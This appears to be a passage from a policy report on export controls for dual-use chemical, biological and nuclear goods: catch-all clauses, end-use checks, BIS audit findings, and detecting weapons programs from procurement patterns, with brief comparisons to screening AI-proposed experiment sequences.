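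In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every member state to maintain effective national controls on exports and on goods passing through its territory. The resolution does not require a catch-all clause. It matters here mainly because it binds countries outside the four groups, including the kind of country where Iraq had moved its purchasing in the 1980s. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, which now refer to the resolution, a member should consider, before approving a listed item, whether weak controls in the recipient country might allow the item to be passed on.

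### One order under several clauses

The clauses look similar, but they differ in who must know something, how sure that person must be, and what happens next.

| Clause | What triggers it | Wording about the goods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group, notice | The authority informs the exporter | "may be intended" for weapons | Licence required |
| EU, notice | The authority informs the exporter | "are or may be intended" for weapons | Licence required |
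| Australia Group and EU, awareness | The exporter is aware | "are intended" for weapons | Exporter notifies, authority decides |
| EU option in 1994 | The exporter has grounds for suspecting | "are intended" for weapons | Exporter notifies, authority decides |
| EU option now | The exporter has grounds for suspecting | "are or may be intended" for weapons | Licence required |
| US, knowledge | The exporter knows, or is aware of a high probability | "will be used" for weapons | Licence required |
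| US, notice | BIS informs the exporter | "unacceptable risk" of use or diversion | Licence required |

Governments can act on a possibility, but the basic European and Australia Group clauses require exporters to act only on something close to a fact. This division makes sense when the government has the intelligence and the exporter knows little beyond the order. It works badly when the exporter has a serious doubt and the government has never heard of the buyer. The suspicion test and the American definition of knowledge both cover this case, but they require different levels of confidence.

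Suppose a company with sales offices in Vienna, Munich and Chicago receives an order for unlisted pumps from a trading firm, which says they are for a fertiliser plant. A sales manager notices that the delivery address belongs to a business that a newspaper once linked to a chemical weapons program. She asks about the plant and gets a vague reply. If asked, she would put the chance of a weapons use at one in four.

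If she is in Vienna, the company needs a licence, because Austria applies the suspicion test and she has grounds for suspicion. If she is in Munich, it doesn't need a licence or have to notify the authorities, because Germany has not adopted the test and she is not aware of a weapons use. If she is in Chicago, the American knowledge rule does not apply, because a one-in-four chance is not a high probability. The rule might apply if she had stopped asking questions because she feared the answers.

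If a remark by the buyer's engineer then leaves the sales manager 90% sure that the pumps are for weapons, the Chicago office now needs a licence. The Munich office's duty to notify is weaker than common sense would suggest, because she could still argue that she strongly believes the pumps are for weapons but is not "aware" of it. If any of the three governments already knows about the site, it can give its exporter notice, and that exporter then needs a licence whatever the sales manager believes. The percentages are illustrative, as none of the clauses sets one.

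The difference between Vienna and Munich matters to buyers as well as to the company's lawyers, because both offices sell the same pumps within a single market. The clause was meant to prevent buyers from profiting from differences between national rules, but leaving the suspicion test optional preserved one of those differences.

### From a doubt to a decision

With these clauses in place, an exporter needs a licence if the item is on a control list, if the exporter meets the knowledge standard, or if the authority has given notice. Under the EU and Australia Group clauses, however, an aware exporter must first notify the authority, which may decide that no licence is necessary.

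The exporter usually starts the process:

1. The exporter looks for the item on the control list. If it is there, the exporter applies for a licence in the ordinary way.
2. If the item is unlisted, the exporter considers what it knows about the end use and the end user. A red flag is a feature of an order that calls for further inquiry before the exporter fills it. Nilsson's example is a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer.
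3. The exporter asks the buyer for an explanation. A good answer may settle the doubt.
4. If the exporter still meets the knowledge standard, it must act before shipping. Under the EU and Australia Group awareness clauses it notifies the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. In the United States it applies for a licence directly or abandons the sale.
5. Officials assess the application. The US Commerce Department refers cases to other agencies, most often the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and in many instances the intelligence agencies take part. They consider such things as the buyer's history and whether the item suits its stated use.
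6. The authority grants the licence, perhaps with conditions on end use or re-export, or refuses it. For chemical and biological weapons, American officials must refuse if they judge that the export would make a material contribution to such weapons.

This procedure makes little use of the government's own information until the exporter comes forward. Under informed notice, the authority contacts the exporter first, to say that a given transaction now needs a licence. Nilsson explains that the American version began after exporters complained, when the clauses were new, that they did not know which end users and end uses worried the government. Officials therefore set up a process in which several agencies review a case and the Commerce Department informs the exporter. The department can send a letter or notify every exporter at once by publishing the end user's name in the *Federal Register*,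 the government's daily journal of regulations.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give specific notice to a company. If the notice is oral, a signed written version must follow within two working days. The notice can cover one transaction or specified items going to a certain end user. An exporter that has received no notice still needs a licence if it knows about a weapons use.

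The power to notify individual companies would have helped Britain in 1978 by letting ministers write to Emerson alone instead of putting inverters on the control list. The American rule does not require BIS to disclose its evidence, so a government can use secret intelligence without showing it to the company. But publishing a name in the *Federal Register* also alerts the buyer, who may place the next order under a different name.

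The knowledge rules bring in few cases relative to the trade they cover. BIS identified 149 businesses in its licensing database that had applied in 2003 for licences that depended on knowledge of an end use or end user. The figure does not show how many other exporters dropped a suspicious sale or failed to recognise one. In its 2004 proposal, BIS offered exporters a safe harbour, which would protect them from enforcement if, before shipping, they reported their red flags and how they had resolved them. It expected to answer most reports within 45 days, a long wait for a company trying to close a sale.

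### Components and whole plants

Paragraph 6 of the Australia Group's guidelines is an explicit rule against evading a control list by ordering an unlisted machine that contains a listed component and then taking the machine apart. It applies if the controlled component is the "principal element" of the unlisted item and the buyer could feasibly remove it or use it for another purpose. Governments are to weigh the quantity, value and technological know-how involved, along with any special circumstances.

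If an unlisted cleaning machine contains a controlled pump that accounts for most of its value and can be removed by undoing a few bolts, the government should treat the sale as a sale of the pump. If the pump is a minor part that the buyer would wreck by removing, the machine can remain uncontrolled. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has almost the same rule in the notes to its dual-use list.

Paragraph 6 also covers the transfer of a whole plant, "on any scale", designed to produce a chemical or biological weapons agent or a controlled precursor. Most of the pipes, tanks and instruments in such a plant could be unlisted, so an inspector checking the packing list might find little to control. The test is what the parts are designed to produce together, so there is no need to argue about the buyer's motive. A plant for a controlled precursor is covered even if the buyer wants the chemical for an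 ordinary industry. The rule could therefore cover plants like Iraq's, which foreign contractors had mostly not designed for weapons.

American law applies the same idea to people and to individual parts. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) prohibits US persons from taking part in the design, construction or export of a whole precursor plant outside the Australia Group countries without a licence. Under the current BIS rule, an exporter also needs a licence for any item that it knows will be used to make such a plant. A supplier that knows about the plant must therefore consider the plant as a whole, even if it is selling only one unlisted pump. This is closer to program-level review than any of the other clauses.

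These rules work when a controlled part is shipped inside something larger, or when a supplier can see the whole plant. They are much less effective against a buyer who orders the parts of a controlled device separately, as Pakistan's agents did with inverter parts in Montreal. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's notes state that the transfer of component parts should not defeat the controls either, but add that governments will "continue to seek a workable definition for component parts", wording that was still there in 2023. Such a definition is hard to write because it has to cover parts that a competent engineer could assemble without also covering screws and wire.

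Splitting up an experiment sequence is more like buying the parts of an inverter separately than hiding a pump in a cleaning machine. A reviewer could copy the rule on whole plants if someone submits the entire sequence at once, but the export guidelines contain no tested definition of when separate steps count as a single sequence.

### What a refused buyer can try

A buyer refused by one country can turn to another. Under the Australia Group's no-undercut rule for listed goods, governments promise to consult the government that denied an export before approving an essentially identical one. Two exports are essentially identical if they go to the same consignee and involve the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with the same or similar specifications and performance. The promise lasts until the denial expires or is withdrawn. After consulting, the second government can still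 approve the export.

The promise to consult before granting a licence does not cover denials under national catch-all provisions. A buyer refused under such a provision in one member country can place the same order in another, and the second government need not consult the first. The second government may not even hear of the order, because the goods are unlisted and the new supplier will apply for a licence only if it knows enough itself or has received notice. Removing the exception would not be enough to close the gap, since the promise has no effect on an export that needs no licence.

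The guidelines give no reason for the exception. One likely reason is that unlisted goods have many suppliers and catch-all refusals often rest on secret intelligence. If such refusals carried the same duty to consult, one government could slow ordinary trade across the group on evidence it was unwilling to share.

The guidelines do encourage participants to exchange information on catch-all denials, as does the Nuclear Suppliers Group. This can be more useful than the no-undercut rule, because a government that learns of another's refusal can notify its own exporters, who then need a licence even if the buyer has aroused no suspicion. But governments decide for themselves what to share, and the one receiving the information still has to work out which companies the buyer might approach. The EU's 1994 regulation went further by requiring a member state that refused a licence, for listed or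 unlisted goods, to inform the licensing authorities of all the others.

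## From the 1990s: how officials judge whether a stated end use is true

A catch-all clause can send a doubtful order to officials for review, but they still have to decide whether the buyer is telling the truth. The Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group publish factors to consider in that decision, which they wrote for listed goods. But US officials process a catch-all application like any other, according to Nilsson, so they ask much the same questions about an unlisted item.

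### The factors and the evidence

The guidelines do not weight the factors and mostly let each government decide what counts as evidence. The table pairs the main factors with evidence that could help an officer assess them.

| Factor | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Whether the item suits the stated use | Product description, quantity, a specialist's opinion |
| Whether the stated use suits the end user | The end user's known work, staff and premises |
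| What the recipient country could do with the item | Intelligence on weapons programs, treaty membership, inspection agreements |
| What intermediaries are doing in the deal | An authenticated certificate naming the importer and the final user |
| Whether the end user has met a refusal or diverted goods before | Other governments' denial notices, licensing records, reports of earlier visits |
| Whether the end user can store and handle the item securely | A visit to the site |
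| Whether the assurances are credible | The end user's record, the strength of export controls along the route |

The Nuclear Suppliers Group separates whether an item suits its stated use from whether that use suits the user, and the inverter case shows why. Pakistan's story passed the first test because inverters do suit textile mills, but it failed the second because the factory that Kit Burdess knew had no means of spinning cloth. An engineer in London could have made the first check, but the second required someone who had seen the factory.

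Some factors concern the country more than the buyer. A nuclear supplier considers whether the recipient state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspection of all its peaceful nuclear work. For chemical and biological goods, officials look at the capabilities and objectives of the state's chemical and biological activities. An honest hospital in a suspect country will therefore get a harder review than an identical hospital elsewhere. This may be unfair to the hospital, but officials have to allow for the possibility that its government will later take the goods.

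The factor on secure handling also applies to honest buyers, since thieves or terrorists could take a dangerous item from a careless laboratory. The Australia Group asks governments to consider this factor only "to the extent possible", probably because secure handling is hard to judge from abroad.

An officer can refuse an export without proving that the buyer is lying. Under the Australia Group's guidelines, a significant risk of diversion is enough, and the nuclear guidelines use the similar phrase "unacceptable risk". Neither set of guidelines defines its term numerically, so two careful officers could agree on every fact and still reach different decisions.

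### An order for six freezers

Suppose a trading company orders six laboratory freezers and tells the manufacturer that a university's veterinary department will store animal blood samples in them. The freezers aren't on any control list. The manufacturer has never dealt with the company before, and the company has turned down free installation without giving a reason. Both are weak red flags. The manufacturer asks for an explanation, gets a vague answer and takes the case to the licensing office.

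The officer first checks whether the freezers suit the stated use and the buyer. Freezers are suitable for blood samples, which a veterinary department is likely to have, but six freezers seems a lot for a department whose website lists only four staff. The officer therefore asks the department itself for a signed statement giving the intended use and the rooms where the freezers will stand, and telephones the university on a number found independently of the order.

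The officer approves the order if the department explains that it stores samples for three animal hospitals, and the university confirms that the trading company handles all its imports and has its own technicians to install equipment. These answers give every oddity an ordinary explanation, confirmed by someone other than the trading company.

The department might instead say that two of the freezers will go to a government institute across the city. The institute does real public-health work but, according to licensing records, once passed imported equipment to another body without permission. The officer could approve four freezers and refuse the other two, or approve all six on condition that they stay at named addresses and that officials may inspect them, though this condition would have little effect if officials are unlikely to visit.

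If the department has never heard of the order, the officer refuses it. The stated end use is false, and the officer doesn't need to find out who really wanted the freezers. The officer would probably also refuse if the paperwork were perfect but an intelligence agency had good evidence of a weapons project in the department's building. The officer might then be unable to tell the manufacturer why.

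An earlier refusal by another government is harder to interpret. It might have concerned a much more sensitive item, or a different department of the same university. The officer should ask that government for its reasons before giving the refusal much weight.

The freezers are the same in every version, so the decision depends on information about the people and places involved. A reviewer who receives only the protocol for a proposed experiment can judge whether the materials suit the stated aim, but has almost no information to answer the other questions.

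### Who takes part in an American review

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the American process in *Export Controls* (2006). BIS first compares the parties on an application with its internal watch list. A match can prompt closer scrutiny but doesn't necessarily lead to a refusal. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application and recommend approval or denial. If a department sends no recommendation within 30 days, it counts as agreeing with BIS.

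BIS also sends some applications to the CIA, which checks whether foreign parties of concern may be involved. BIS began sending more after the attacks of September 2001. The CIA makes no recommendation, so other officials must decide how much weight to give its information relative to the other factors.

Agencies can escalate disagreements through a formal dispute process, as far as the President. In fiscal year 2005, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed almost 17,000 applications, of which 143 entered that process and none reached the President. Its 48 licensing officers also answered exporters' questions about how to classify their products. By calendar year 2025, the number of applications had risen to about 30,500, with an average processing time of 62 days, according to the BIS *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025.

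### Statements and visits

An end-user statement is the final user's written account of what the goods are for and where they will be. Under the nuclear guidelines, a supplier should obtain one before authorising a listed item, along with an explicit assurance that neither the item nor "any replica thereof" will be used in a nuclear explosive or uninspected fuel-cycle activity. The replica wording covers a buyer who keeps the original at the stated location and copies it for a weapons program. If the recipient country does not follow the guidelines, the supplier should also obtain a promise that the item will not be passed to a third country without the supplier's consent.

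Iraq's brokers showed that an end-use certificate is weak evidence by itself, but a statement that names a building and a use gives an inspector something specific to check.

American officials make two kinds of visit, which BIS calls end-use checks. In a pre-licence check, they visit before shipment to establish whether the end user is genuine. In a post-shipment verification, they visit afterwards to see whether the goods are there and in the stated use. Specialists choose the cases from shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports. An export control officer stationed abroad usually makes the visit and recommends one of three ratings:

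- Favourable means that the end user is complying with the licence and the regulations.
- Unfavourable means that the officer found signs of a violation, such as goods going to a different user.
- Unverified means that the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or nobody could find it.

BIS needs the host country's cooperation to carry out end-use checks. According to a law-firm summary, *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach to Preventing PRC Access to Critical U.S. Technology* (2024), checks in China require Chinese approval and must take place within 180 days of shipment. In other countries officers may have up to five years. Axelrod (2023), then head of enforcement at BIS, told Congress that the agency had clarified its policy in October 2022: a host government's failure to schedule checks in time can be grounds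 for adding the unchecked companies to the Entity List. Parties on this public list are subject to special licence requirements. BIS also keeps a public Unverified List of parties whose legitimacy it could not confirm. In 2023 it added 63 parties to that list after end-use checks, including 31 in China because checks were not scheduled in time, according to testimony by Kurland (2024). Listing companies over late checks puts pressure on the host government, but an honest company can be listed because of a delay it did not cause.

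In fiscal year 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. Its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) gives just over 1,440 in 60 countries for the previous year. Only 54 of the 2025 checks were pre-licence checks. The other 97% took place after the goods had left, when a bad result could affect the buyer's next order but could not stop the one being checked.

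The best recent figures on results cover Russia and Belarus and come from the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026). Many of these checks took place in other countries, because BIS was looking for goods that might pass through them to Russia. Of 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers rated 38 unfavourable (about 6%) and 94 unverified (about 14%). BIS combines the two groups when it reports that almost 20% were "non-favorable". But an unverified result may mean only that a company has moved, so 20% is not the share of buyers who misused their goods.

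The auditors wrote that checks covered less than 1% of exported items and gave no assurance of reducing the threat. BIS fairly objected to the 1% figure because most American exports are outside its jurisdiction or, like farm goods, pose little risk. It also argued that the results showed its checks were effective. The auditors replied that BIS still lacked a systematic, risk-based way to decide how many checks it needed. The results don't show how much diversion the checks missed. BIS chose these cases because they looked risky, so their failure rate does not indicate the rate among shipments it didn't check. If BIS also visited a random sample of controlled shipments, it could begin to estimate that rate.

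### Twenty years of audits

GAO's 2006 report found gaps in the watch list used for the first and simplest step of the review. The list had about 50,000 names, but GAO identified 147 missing parties whose records gave BIS reason to include them. BIS had barred five of them from exporting, and another 28 were organisations that the State Department had identified as committing acts of terror. At least two parties were missing because each employee involved thought someone else had added them.

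The screening software also did not read every part of the application form, so it missed some parties on at least 1,187 applications over eight years. BIS officials knew of the problem but had not worked out how many cases it affected. They thought that review by other agencies reduced the risk. However, officials at Defense and State told GAO that they kept no watch lists for these applications and expected BIS to have screened everyone already, so their reviews did not add a second watch-list check.

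GAO also found that BIS had never systematically evaluated whether its controls protected American interests. BIS measured how quickly it completed the early steps of a review, but not whether its decisions were right. Officials said they had tried to develop measures of effectiveness but that other agencies had not cooperated. BIS relied instead on intelligence reports and conversations with industry, and one senior official said "it stands to reason" that the controls had limited some parties' access to technology. The Commerce Department disagreed with the findings, and GAO stood by them. A year later, Calvaresi-Barr (2007) testified for GAO in *Export Controls* that BIS had still not done a systematic assessment.

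The controls' effectiveness is hard to measure because that requires estimating what weapons programs would have obtained without them. This difficulty does not excuse leaving a name off a watch list, and later auditors found similar lapses in following up on visits. In 2020 the Commerce Department's inspector general reported that specialists used different methods to choose end-use checks and that some checks stayed open for years. BIS agreed to write procedures, but when the auditors returned, they found that the new guides covered how to enter data but not how to choose risky shipments.

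For the May 2026 audit of the Russia and Belarus checks, auditors interviewed all eight specialists who selected the checks. Most did not mention using the main guidance on selection, and one was not familiar with it. One specialist looked at shipments from the previous 12 months, while another went back five years. The auditors also reviewed 157 checks and found that 111 lacked supporting records in the case system. Staff produced documents for 79 of these when asked, but for seven they could not find even the report of the visit. Of the 94 unverified checks, 15 had not led to an entry on the watch list, and another 19 led to one only after the auditors asked.

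The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) covered 642 post-shipment checks on exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. Of these, 99 were still open in the case system, and 23 had never taken place. BIS managers learned of the problem from the auditors, partly because the system could not alert anyone to an overdue check. BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations on monitoring.

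Licensing decisions have a better record. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarises another inspector general's report in *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. The report found the licence approval process adequate for reducing the risk of inappropriate exports to China's military, but found that BIS had not minimised the unauthorised release of controlled technology and software.

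These audits mostly test whether officials followed a sound process. They don't show how often officials judged an end use correctly. The May 2026 auditors concluded that BIS still could not really measure how much its checks improved compliance. BIS declined their recommendation to work out how many checks would be enough, arguing that a target would encourage staff to rush. The auditors pointed out that BIS already set yearly targets for the number of checks.

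A staff shortage explains part of the record. BIS had only 12 export control officers abroad in 2025, which it called "far too few", and it asked for 40 more in its fiscal year 2027 budget request, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*. More officers could make more visits, but someone would still have to record the results and act on them.

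### What an exporter can reasonably know

Most orders ship without any official judging whether the stated end use is true. Calvaresi-Barr reported that 99.98% of unlisted items subject to the Commerce Department's rules left the United States without a licence in 2005. The exporter was often the only person who could question the end use.

Exporters objected early on that this made them responsible for things they could not know. A manufacturer sees an order and perhaps a website, while the government has intelligence reports, other countries' denials and records of earlier visits. The exporters' objection led to the system of informed notice. Nilsson, who reported the objection, was a government official and may have described it more mildly than the exporters did, though he conceded that the controls had at times burdened industry.

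The official reply has two parts. One is guidance on recognising red flags, which BIS supplements with advice by telephone and email. It answered 35,516 inquiries in fiscal year 2025. Under Project Guardian, BIS also warns manufacturers that procurement networks are seeking their particular products and asks them to report suspicious requests.

The other part is informed notice, which officials can give when an exporter asks about a proposed transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2023 Annual Report* describes a newer version, "red flag" letters that told American companies which third parties were supplying Russia with American goods.

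The reply is fairly strong on the narrow question of liability. The catch-all's knowledge rule does not apply to an exporter who had no reason for suspicion and did not avoid finding out. The freezer manufacturer would not break the rule by shipping to a convincing front company. Notice then helps when the government knows something the exporter doesn't.

The reply is weaker on how much an exporter must do after noticing something odd. The freezer manufacturer can learn from the guidance that it should ask why the buyer refused installation, but not how good the answer must be. An official who reviews the sale years later, knowing where the freezers went, may find the warning signs much clearer than the sales manager did. A large company can pay specialists to investigate and document each doubt, but a small one may have to give up the sale or take a risk it cannot measure.

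Notice also works only if officials pass on what they learn, and the May 2026 audit suggests that they often didn't. None of the 29 unverified checks in fiscal year 2022 led to an entry on the public Unverified List, and only 8 of the 65 in the following year did. BIS does not require an entry in every case, but specialists told the auditors that they should have nominated parties in 19 of them. In one, a company supposedly in Hong Kong had not answered BIS's request for a check and had no premises there. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it, so another exporter consulting the list would have found no warning.

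## 1991 to 2021: finding a weapons program in the pattern of its purchases

An exporter who finds no warning on an official list may still notice that an order looks odd beside other orders. In 1978, Britain linked Pakistan's scattered purchases to a centrifuge plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors did the same kind of analysis for Iraq with much better records. Companies, research laboratories and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later tried to spot such patterns while the buying was still under way.

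Detecting a weapons program from its purchases is much harder before the goods ship than afterwards. Inspectors who reconstruct a program already suspect a particular country and may be able to search its files, while an exporter or official trying to detect one in advance has to pick out a few orders from a large volume of ordinary trade. Successful reconstruction is therefore only weak evidence that anyone could have spotted the same purchases in time.

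### More growth media than Iraq's hospitals could use

UNMOVIC's predecessor, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), began inspecting Iraq in 1991. Iraq told the inspectors that its military biological work had been basic research by ten people, who had produced ten papers and no weapons. According to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, an account on GlobalSecurity.org, the inspectors' breakthrough came in late 1994 and concerned growth media, the nutrient mixtures in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals need small amounts to diagnose infections, while a weapons program needs large amounts to produce an agent.

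UNSCOM (1995) reported to the Security Council in April that an Iraqi state import office had bought nearly 39,000 kg of growth media in 1988, supposedly for hospital laboratories. By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. The purchase would have lasted them about two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years.

Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake. A clerk can order ten or a hundred times too much by accident, so the inspectors looked for facts that a mistake would not explain. The media had come in drums of 25 to 100 kg, although diagnostic laboratories normally receive packs of 1 kg or less because the contents spoil soon after opening. The order covered only a few types of media, and these were not the types hospitals use most. Iraq had also bought more media in 1989 and 1990. Meanwhile, the health ministry had kept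 buying small quantities through its own import office, including two types that the other office had bought by the ton only months earlier.

About 17 tons of growth media were missing. Iraq said it had sent them to hospitals in several regions, where rioters destroyed the media and the paperwork after the Gulf War. By this account, Iraq had sent no media to regions that escaped the riots, and had not replaced the losses even though it still had plenty in storage. Iraq also produced delivery documents, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

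A supplier's records helped inspectors press the point. According to UNMOVIC, inspectors identified the supplier from original packaging found in Iraq, and the supplier told them which types of media it had sold and how much. Iraq knew that inspectors were talking to its former suppliers but not what they had learned. In many cases it volunteered the names of suppliers the inspectors had not known about, presumably because it feared being caught in an omission.

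Iraq admitted to an offensive biological program in July 1995. An article from the Middle East Policy Council places the first admission shortly before Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamal, defected in August. The purchase records therefore deserve much of the credit for the admission, but not for everything inspectors learned afterwards. UNSCOM (1999) divided its disarmament effort into the periods before and after the defection, which led to an extensive cache of documents. In October 1995, UNSCOM (1995) reported that Iraq's new information contradicted some of the commission's earlier assessments. The inspectors had worked out that a program existed but did not know its full extent.

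The inspectors reconstructed this pattern about six years after the main purchase, when they could examine the leftover drums and compare them with Iraq's declarations about its hospitals. A seller in 1988 might have wondered why a hospital wanted drums, but it had no national consumption figure to compare with the order and may not have known about the other orders.

Quantity can occasionally reveal a program in advance. Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013) report in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* that in late 2011 an Iranian trading company used a commercial Chinese website to look for enough magnets for tens of thousands of centrifuges. The dimensions matched the magnets in one of Iran's centrifuge models, so a reader who knew the design could have recognised the purpose from the enquiry alone, though most enquiries are much less revealing.

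### Goods that make sense together

Someone who buys malted barley, hops, a large steel pot and a thousand bottle caps from four shops is probably brewing beer. Each shop sees an ordinary sale. To make the inference, someone must know what brewing requires and see all four purchases.

Governments can apply this reasoning by giving officials and companies a watch list of the goods that a particular process needs. BIS uses a different kind of watch list, made up of names, to screen licence applications. Albright and colleagues recommend wider use of watch lists of goods because they often reveal that one country is seeking a suspicious combination of items. A supplier government can then focus on that country's remaining orders.

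The IAEA keeps a more detailed reference, the Physical Model. The agency's *D&IS Programme 2012–2013* describes it as a technical encyclopaedia of the stages of nuclear work and the signs that point to each. At the time, staff were breaking the text into small pieces and linking it to the agency's trade-analysis tools, presumably so that an analyst could look up an item and find which processes use it. The model needs regular updating. In 2007 the agency asked Britain, France and the United States to help revise the volume on building the weapon itself, but no country had accepted when it wrote the 2012–2013 plan.

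How much a combination reveals depends on what else the buyer's country makes. North Korea has few civilian industries that use watch-list goods, so Albright and colleagues argue that a Chinese border official who finds even one item should be suspicious. In Germany, an analyst might need to see five or six such items together before taking an interest.

UNSCOM also used this method in its 1995 report on a plant at Al Hakam, which Iraq said it had built to make animal feed. The plant had expensive air filtration that feed production does not require, and its layout and security were more like those of a military site. Iraq had also falsified an end-user certificate for equipment it installed there. Iraq claimed that the filters prevented the spread of animal diseases, but it needed a separate explanation for each of the other oddities. This too was reconstruction, and it relied on inspectors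 who could walk around the site.

A buyer can make combinations of goods harder to recognise by producing some of them domestically or by ordering others it does not need. Iraq's nuclear program did something similar when it mixed the shopping lists of several projects. An analyst who knows only one way to carry out a process may also overlook a buyer who has chosen another.

### Identical enquiries to several sales offices

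The pattern is sometimes in how a buyer asks for the goods. *Detecting the Barrage Approach to Illicit Procurement* (Albright, Brannan and Scheel, 2009) describes a case at a large, unnamed European manufacturer of vacuum equipment. Vacuum pumps have many industrial uses, but gas centrifuges also depend on them, and Pakistan's enrichment program regularly needed replacements. The manufacturer's many subsidiaries and sales agents forwarded suspicious enquiries to a single export control office at headquarters, which kept them in one database.

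In October 2006, two trading companies began sending enquiries for pumps and repair kits. Trading Company A was a suspected buyer for Pakistan's secret nuclear program, and Trading Company B was based in Dubai. The enquiries concerned two different sets of goods:

| Date in 2006 | Sender | Goods | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Company A | First set | Four sales agents in Germany, the Netherlands and France |
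| 14 October | Company A | Second set | The German office |
| 16 October | Company B | Second set | The German office and one in Singapore |
| 19 October | Company A | First set | Another European sales agent |
| 1 November | Company A | Second set | The German office again |

The Singapore office received one enquiry from a Dubai trader and could not know that a different company had sent the same enquiry to Germany two days earlier. The export control office looked at who the trading companies were, whether they named an end user, which sales offices they approached and how often they repeated their enquiries. Checking the goods would not have helped much, because the items in such enquiries are often not on any control list.

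Some of this behaviour has innocent explanations. An honest buyer might ask several offices for a quotation to get a better price. Even two traders sending the same list could be competing for one customer's contract, although they should then be able to name the customer. But the export control office concluded that the goods were probably for Pakistan's centrifuges, told the sales offices not to supply them and notified the authorities.

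This was detection in advance, because the office acted before the manufacturer had sold anything. But nobody publicly confirmed the end use, and Albright and colleagues do not report whether another manufacturer filled the orders. The trading companies were still looking for suspect items in 2007 and 2008. They expected most of their enquiries to fail, so they sent many at once and hoped that some sales office had not heard about the others.

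The manufacturer could notice the repetition without secret intelligence, as long as its sales offices had to forward what they received. Competing cloud laboratories have no common office to forward to.

### How often a flag is right

Albright and colleagues estimate that less than 0.1% of the enquiries this manufacturer received were illicit. Illicit enquiries are so rare that it is difficult to design a useful flag, a test that marks an enquiry as suspicious.

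Suppose the manufacturer receives 100,000 enquiries, of which 100, or 0.1%, are illicit. It has a very good flag, which catches 90% of the illicit enquiries and wrongly marks only 1% of the honest ones. The flag therefore marks 90 illicit enquiries and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Of the 1,089 enquiries it marks, only about 8% are illicit.

If the export control office refused every flagged enquiry, it would turn away 11 honest customers for each illicit one. But reading 1,089 enquiries carefully would be much easier than reading 100,000. The flag is therefore useful for choosing which enquiries to examine, but it doesn't justify refusing a sale on its own.

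If the office adds a second, independent flag of the same quality and examines only enquiries that both flags mark, it will examine 81 of the illicit enquiries and about 10 of the honest ones. About 89% of the enquiries it examines will then be illicit, but it will miss 19 illicit enquiries, compared with 10 with one flag.

Calculating with odds gives the same result. Each independent flag multiplies the odds that an enquiry is illicit by 90, which is the 90% catch rate divided by the 1% false-alarm rate. The odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to 90 to 999 after one flag and 8,100 to 999 after two.

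Real flags are seldom independent, because one underlying fact often triggers several. For example, an office might have one flag for buyers with no website and another for buyers who do not name an end user. A small, new and honest trading firm could easily trigger both. If half of the honest enquiries with the first flag also had the second, both flags would mark about 500 honest enquiries instead of 10. Only about 14% of the enquiries with both flags would then be dishonest, even though each flag was as accurate as before.

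Both flags can also miss the same enquiry, because a well-funded buyer who sets up a convincing company will have a website and a named end user. The enquiries that escape notice are therefore likely to come from the more capable programs. A second flag is most useful when it depends on a different source of information, such as a site visit or another company's records, because a single false story is less likely to get past both.

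The true rate of illicit enquiries to the manufacturer was below 0.1%, perhaps well below. If it were only 0.01%, one flag would be right less than 1% of the time, and two independent flags about 45%. Nobody knows the equivalent rate for experiment sequences that AI systems propose, so a reviewer cannot yet calculate how likely a flag on one is to be right.

### Companies and shipments as a network

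A company may also attract suspicion because of the companies it trades with. *Signatures of Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks*, a conference paper from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, addresses the splitting problem by looking at many trade records together.

The researchers represented trade as a graph, with a point for each company and a line for each shipment between two companies. They measured how similar two graphs were by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. For example, one graph might show a manufacturer shipping to a trader, who ships to a factory. If another graph is the same except that a second manufacturer also supplies the trader, the distance is two, because the second graph adds one company and one shipment. Software estimated the distance between every pair of graphs to find the most similar ones. Analysts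 could also compare one company's trade in different periods to see when it changed.

An analyst could use this method to look for networks that resemble a known smuggling operation. But many honest distributors also buy from several manufacturers and sell to one factory, so the resemblance is weak evidence of smuggling. *Identifying Signatures of Illicit Nuclear Trafficking* (White, Lewis and McNeil, 2015) reports that an algorithm from the same laboratory identified procurement networks in non-sensitive examples, and compares the algorithm with human analysis. The summaries of the two papers give no error rates, so it is hard to know how the method would perform on real trade.

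In *Automated Detection of Anomalous Shipping Manifests to Identify Illicit Trade*, Sanfilippo and Chikkagoudar (2013) used software to group similar shipping records so that unusual shipments would stand out. They found that the groups made good sense to people who inspected them. This is a reasonable test of the grouping, but it does not show that the unusual shipments were illicit.

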